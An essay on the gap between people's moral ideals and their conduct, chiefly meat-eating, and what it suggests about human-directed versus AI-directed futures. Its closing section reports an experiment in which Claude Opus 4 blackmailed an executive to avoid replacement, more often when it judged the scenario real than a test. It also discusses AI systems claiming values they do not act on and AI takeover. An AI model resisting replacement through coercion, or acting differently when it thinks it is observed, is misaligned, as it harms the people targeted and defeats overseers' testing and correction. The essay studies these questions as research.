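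In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would dismiss the idea of reflecting on what is good, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or find their ideal selves unpleasantly alien. A mild example is a man who buys his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that endless reflection would turn him against it. Others might only want help acting on views they already hold, as politicians choose advisers who share their general outlook.

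Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that hearing the ideal self's reasons would help, because a conclusion that takes ages of thought to reach may make no sense to someone who has only an afternoon to think about it. They compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

This claim is a guess about how people would react to something that nobody has offered them. One reply is that an hour in a classroom is weak evidence about long and well-informed reflection, and Forethought itself notes that people have done very little moral reflection so far. A person who reflects gradually also never has to defer to a version of herself whose views seem alien. She decides whether she agrees with each step before taking the next, so the view she ends up with is her own even if it would have shocked her at the start. The primatologist Jane Goodall, for example, said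 that she became a vegetarian after reading Singer's book *Animal Liberation*.

But gradual reflection gives people many chances to stop. Someone who closes her eyes during an 11-minute film may not choose to spend a year learning about farms. The ethicists are also a problem for this reply, because many have reflected for decades and have mostly changed their opinions but not what they eat. However, they reflected among colleagues who ate meat, at a time when a meatless meal was often worse or harder to find. Nobody has observed what long reflection does when everyone reflects and the better choice requires little sacrifice.

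### Which way reflection moves people

Reflection can narrow the gap by improving people's conduct or by lowering their ideals, and both happen to some extent. The students at Riverside bought less meat, while those who read the case against luxuries became a little more attached to them. In Bastian and colleagues' experiment, students who were about to eat roast meat attributed less of a mind to the animal after writing about where meat comes from. This suggests that people are more likely to lower their ideals when they have already committed to the act.

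On meat, though, reflection changes people's ideals more than their behavior. More people come to condemn factory farming, but what they eat changes less. Reflection therefore improves behavior, but usually not enough to keep up with the new opinions, so the gap widens.

How much that matters depends on what the better choice costs. In the second Riverside study, the class multiplied the odds that a larger purchase would contain no meat by about 1.4. If the Campbell formula is right and the same multiplier applied to people in Carol's town, an hour's class would have these effects:

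| How easy it is to buy the substitute | Share buying it before the class | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 12% | 16% |
| Moderately easy | 50% | 59% |
| Very easy | 88% | 91% |

As with other differences in concern under this formula, the class would have the largest effect in the middle row. The calculation assumes that Carol's neighbors would all agree to attend the class and would respond to it like students in southern California.

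## Arguments from the gap about a future directed by humans

Robin Hanson and Matthew Barnett expect people to go on serving mainly themselves if they keep control of a world with powerful AI and enormous wealth, and they cite present behavior as evidence. Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and William MacAskill accept most of the same facts but are more hopeful. All five have to infer from people like Carol what a society that nobody has seen would be like.

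### Hanson on ideals about distant things

Hanson builds on construal level theory, which holds that people think abstractly about things that are distant in time, space or social relation and in detail about things that are close. He calls these "far" and "near" thinking. In *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs* he suggests that the two give different answers because a mind has to both make good decisions and impress other people. People's opinions about distant matters seldom affect them, so their far thinking can serve to impress others while their near thinking guides their decisions. That would explain why people say they care about distant generations but save nothing for them.

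His case against trusting ideals about the future comes to this:

- Far thinking makes people sound more moral than their decisions are.
- People use far thinking when they discuss the distant future.
- Those who live in that future will make their decisions up close, as people do now.
- Therefore, what people say about the distant future overstates how well anyone will behave in it.

*Beware Commitment* describes an experiment that supports this. Researchers asked people about programs they felt they should support but did not much want, such as a policy on gas prices. People who heard that the program would start in the distant future, for example in two years, supported it more than those who heard that it would start as soon as possible.

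Hanson adds that people rarely bind themselves to their ideals. Few sign contracts that would punish them for failing to lose weight, for instance. California's cage laws are a partial counterexample, because they are commitments of the kind he says people avoid. But the 2008 law took effect only in 2015, and the 2018 law took full effect in 2022. These delays fit Hanson's theory, because a distant law is easier to support.

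In *Beware Far Values*, Hanson argues that people balance values and practical constraints about right in small, near choices such as what to have for lunch, so they must be mistaken when they give values more weight in far choices. Hanson's readers replied that people also make near choices such as driving home drunk or putting off opening a retirement account, and that they arrange in advance to prevent them by handing over the car keys or signing up for payroll deductions. Hanson suggests that perhaps neither near nor far thinking is a person's true thinking.

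His argument is a good reason to discount ideals about the distant future, but it has less bearing on abundance than it seems to. In near thinking, people focus on practical constraints, and abundance would remove many of them, so Carol could keep thinking about dinner exactly as she does now and still buy the substitute.

### Barnett on AI that serves its owners

Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, starts from the aim of AI alignment, which he defines as getting AI systems to try to do what people want. He predicts what would happen if researchers succeeded:

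- Aligned AI would mainly make people much richer.
- People spend most of their wealth on themselves, their families and their friends.
- When moral and selfish preferences seriously conflict, the selfish ones usually win, as they do with meat.
- Therefore, people would use aligned AI mostly for their own consumption, and might cause a great deal of suffering in the process.

He cites 2019 figures in which the median American household devoted 3.1% of its spending to gifts and charity. He doesn't expect AI companies to correct the problem, because customers would rather buy an AI that works for them than one that works for all sentient beings. An aligned AI might obey the law, but laws reflect what society wants and allow people to eat meat.

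Barnett accepts that preventing suffering may one day cost people almost nothing, but he objects to optimists assuming that it will. When a critic suggested that selfish desires would be fairly easy to satisfy in a much richer world, he answered that people today are far richer than their ancestors but not obviously more altruistic. The evidence on billionaires mostly supports him.

However, the 3.1% is a poor measure of what people will do together, because it leaves out laws and the taxes that pay for most help to strangers. Nobody could have told from Californians' household budgets in 2018 that most voters were about to ban eggs from caged hens. Barnett's forecast is therefore stronger for a future in which each person directs her own AI than for one in which people also vote on what the AIs may do.

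Trade could also help a moral minority. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's 2025 summary of his essay with Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of a trade between environmentalists who want to preserve the Earth's ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible. The environmentalists could control the Earth while the utilitarians settled distant galaxies.

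The same could happen in Carol's town. Suppose 950 of its 1,000 people slightly prefer farmed chicken but would switch to cultivated chicken for $10 a year, and each of the other 50 would pay $200 a year to spare the birds:

Cost of paying everyone else to switch: 950 × $10 = $9,500

What the 50 would pay: 50 × $200 = $10,000

The farms could close even though 95% of the town hardly cared. Today the 50 would struggle to organize this, but Forethought thinks AI could make contracts reliable and cheap to arrange. The danger is that someone could also threaten to open new farms unless the 50 paid him.

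### Christiano on patience

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2013 that the future would probably be much more altruistic than the present. He reasoned that people who care most about the distant future will save more and do more to shape the next generation, so they should gain influence. He also thinks what people want for the distant future resembles what they say is right more than their everyday behavior. If both claims hold, people's moral views will increasingly influence the future.

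The effect of patience could be enormous. Suppose patient people own 1% of the world's wealth and it grows by 5% a year, while everyone else's grows by 4% because they spend more. After 1,000 years:

(1.05 / 1.04)^1,000 ≈ 14,300

Each dollar the patient people started with would have grown about 14,300 times as much as anyone else's, and they would own more than 99% of the total, even though nobody's character would have changed. Christiano adds that natural selection need not favor selfishness among agents who plan ahead, because someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to acquire resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself.

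But patient people need not be kind, since religious and political fanatics care about the distant future too. In a simple model of how values spread, a group with good values starts at 1% of the population, spreads faster than the indifferent majority and eventually takes over. If the model also includes a fanatical group that starts at 0.2% and spreads even faster, the good group grows to about a fifth of the population and then shrinks.

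Christiano and Hanson agree that people express better values about distant matters, but disagree about whether those values will have any influence. On Christiano's argument, influence would pass to the few who act on their long-term aims, not to everyone who mentions such aims in a survey. The best evidence of their values would therefore be the endowments, churches and political movements that people have built to outlast themselves, whose record is mixed. Christiano acknowledged that his impression of people's long-term values came mostly from academics and intellectuals.

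### Shulman on mistakes and MacAskill on motives

Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, discussed government after advanced AI in a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He is hopeful partly because AI could give governments and voters better knowledge. Governments often fail by their own standards. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, they wanted a vaccine quickly but kept rules and officials that slowed it down. A trustworthy AI adviser could tell them which changes would bring the vaccine sooner, and voters with similar advisers could see when a government ignored the advice. If much of the bad behavior of groups comes from mistakes, it could improve without anyone becoming more altruistic.

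This works best when people share a goal and want to reach it. Carol's adviser could tell her how her chicken lived, but she may not ask, just as many people in the experiments on strategic ignorance did not press a button to get free information. She could also ask it to help her defend what she already does. Shulman himself discusses the risk that a society will use AI to lock in the values it happens to have.

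In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues from people's motives that we can expect the future to be good on balance. He observes that people sometimes produce good things because those things are good, but rarely produce bad things because those things are bad. He infers that people should produce more good than evil as they gain more power to achieve their aims.

Carol's shopping fits MacAskill's observation, since she would not pay an extra cent for a chicken that had suffered. But this may protect animals very little, because farms cause enormous suffering that customers don't want. His argument therefore also depends on such side effects becoming cheap to avoid, and on people bothering to avoid them.

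Spite is also more common than his observation might suggest. In an experiment published in 2009, Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh let pairs of people destroy part of each other's earnings for no gain. People seldom did so when the victim would know who was responsible. When random losses hid who was responsible, they chose to destroy money about 40% of the time. The sums were small, and some people may have wanted to finish ahead of their partner or expected their partner to destroy money too. Still, the result weakens the claim that people cause harm only to gain something for themselves.

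### From shoppers to whoever holds power

Nearly all the evidence on the gap concerns ordinary people, but a small group or a single ruler might direct the future. More people than MacAskill expected have told him that there would still be a good chance of a nearly ideal outcome in that case.

If the ruler were like Carol, they might have a point. A ruler could free every hen by signing an order and never notice the cost, so even a concern as faint as hers would be enough to prompt the order.

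People who seize power usually want it more than others do and are readier to hurt those who resist, so the behavior of ordinary shoppers may be a poor guide to how rulers would act. Power may also change them. In 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues published experiments in which leaders divided money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total, and they did so more often when they had more followers and more ways of dividing the money. More honest leaders did this less at first, but power still corrupted them over time.

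The laboratory stakes were only a little money, and laws, rivals and elections constrain real leaders. AI could remove some of those constraints. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, and they sometimes refuse. If machines did their jobs, he wouldn't need their consent. The evidence from ballots would then be of little use, because Californians' willingness to pay $17 a year for better lives for hens affected the law only because they could vote.

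### From animals to digital minds

Future victims may not be animals. If some AI systems turn out to be conscious, people could own and use them in very large numbers. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, as 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* points out. If computers became as efficient, a data center using one gigawatt could run as many minds as a large country has people:

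1,000,000,000 watts / 20 watts = 50 million

In a survey of Americans that Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute published in 2025, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for them. This resembles the polls on farming, in which most people opposed cruelty but fewer supported measures that would require sacrifices from them. The respondents to the AI survey also had no sentient AIs to give up.

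Whether people would live up to these answers depends on how much they would have to give up. Barnett thinks it fairly likely that the capacity to suffer could make AIs more productive or cheaper to train. If so, treating them well would mean giving up output, and cheap technology would create a new conflict instead of ending one. If the suffering itself produced these benefits, there would be no substitute like cultivated meat.

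Sharing fairly with digital minds could require humans to give up even more. Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have pointed out that if digital minds became numerous enough, an equal basic income for every citizen, human or digital, would fall below what a human needs to survive. An equal vote for each would leave humans a tiny minority of voters, a loss of power that Carol's concern for chickens has never required of her. Even very rich people might refuse to give up that much.

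Forethought also argues that much past moral progress came from mistreated people who organized and demanded better, whereas companies could train digital minds to approve of their situation whatever it was like. Chickens can't organize either, though film of a crowded shed can disturb viewers. But an AI saying it was content would disturb nobody, even if that was false.

There are also reasons for hope. People have no lifelong habit of mistreating digital minds, as many do of eating animals, and an AI can speak up for itself if its makers let it. Laws against mistreatment also face less opposition when they are passed before an industry depends on it, as the fur bans suggest.

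### From avoiding harm to producing good

Most studies of the gap test whether people will stop doing something they think is wrong. This leaves little evidence about whether people would try to make the future as good as possible, which matters because a future without cruelty could still be far worse than it might have been.

Christiano thinks that a small amount of deliberate effort would go a long way. Selfish people have little reason to create large happy populations, so he expects altruists to produce most of the value in the future even if they control only 1% of the resources. Suppose a unit of resources does 1,000 times as much good when someone uses it for that purpose as when good is only a side effect:

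Altruists: 1% × 1,000 = 10

Everyone else: 99% × 1 ≈ 1

Altruists would then produce about 91% of the good. But if everyone else did harm on balance, at 20 per unit, the harm would total 99% × 20 ≈ 20, more than the good the altruists did. So Barnett could be right about how people will spend their wealth, and Christiano could be right about where most of the good will come from, and we still wouldn't know whether the future was better than nothing.

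MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives a reason to think that a nearly ideal future is hard to reach. He suggests that a future's value may be a product of several factors rather than a sum. The factors might include how many beings there are, how well they live and how they treat one another. If there were five such factors and a society achieved 60% of what was possible on each, it would achieve only a small part of the whole:

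0.6^5 ≈ 8%

A society could do fairly well by ordinary standards and still lose most of what was possible. MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will on average be between 5% and 10% as good as it could be, leaving aside the risk of vast suffering. This does not contradict his 2022 book, because a future that falls this far short can still be good on balance. But in his recent work he has much less faith that people will aim at the good.

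### The comparison with AI

A reader would need a separate estimate of what AI would value, not just a low opinion of people, to conclude from this gap that AI would make better use of the future than people.

Suppose we rate a future directed by humans at 8 out of 100. Suppose also that an AI in control has some chance of holding excellent values and creating a future worth 80, and otherwise creates one worth nothing:

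With a 5% chance of excellent values: 5% × 80 = 4

With a 20% chance: 20% × 80 = 16

The human future is better in the first case and worse in the second, although our opinion of humans is the same in both. A small chance that the AI would create suffering, on purpose or as a side effect, could change the answer again.

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) compares a future directed by humans with one directed by unaligned AIs, which don't share human preferences, from several moral standpoints. He thinks that for a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible regardless of who has it, much depends on whether such AIs would be conscious or would create conscious beings. He finds considerations on both sides and tentatively concludes that alignment may make little difference by that standard. Someone who cares most about humanity's survival, or about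 people alive today, has a much stronger reason to keep humans in control.

The gap provides an argument for AI. Developers train AI systems on what people write and reward them for answers that people approve of, so an AI might learn people's stated attitudes without their appetites. It doesn't crave chicken or have to feed children who refuse lentils. If Carol's stated views are better than her behavior, an AI that acted on those views might treat animals better than she does.

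An AI can also claim values that it doesn't act on. In a 2025 study, Hua Shen and colleagues compared the values that language models claimed with the actions they chose in described situations, and often found a mismatch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment the same year with a result similar to hypothetical bias. Its model Claude Opus 4 managed email for an imaginary company and learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of cases when it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% when it wrote that the situation was a test. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave few other options and has since replaced that model, so these percentages don't show how current systems would behave. The difference between them does show why a polite answer is weak evidence of what an AI would do with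 power.

Researchers can study an AI in ways they can't study Carol. They can run the same model thousands of times while varying how much it must give up to act well, and they can examine its internal workings. That helps only if the model can't tell when it is being tested, and researchers would still need assumptions about which of its actions were mistakes.

It also matters which humans and AIs we compare. Davidson compares a takeover by an AI with a takeover by people. The gap is poor evidence about either, since most people who show it would never attempt a coup. The good behavior of ordinary AI assistants is also not much evidence about an AI that has seized power, because that AI would already have acted against what people wanted. Studies of ordinary people are most informative about futures in which power remains widely shared.

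People could also stay in charge at first but build an AI to carry out their ideals instead of their everyday wants. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is one such proposal. Hanson is wary of it because he thinks people's conduct is a compromise between near and far thinking, and such an AI could let far thinking override near thinking completely. He considers the reply that the proposal rules out mistakes by definition, since the AI would act on what people would want if they knew more. He answers that designers would have to fill in many details, and that their own far ideals would influence their choices.

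An AI with fixed aims would also be hard to correct. California's voters tightened their first law on hens after ten years and could tighten it again. Shared human control keeps such corrections possible, which is a reason to prefer it even for someone who thinks poorly of what people do today. But this advantage would be lost if a group of people used AI to fix its own values in place.
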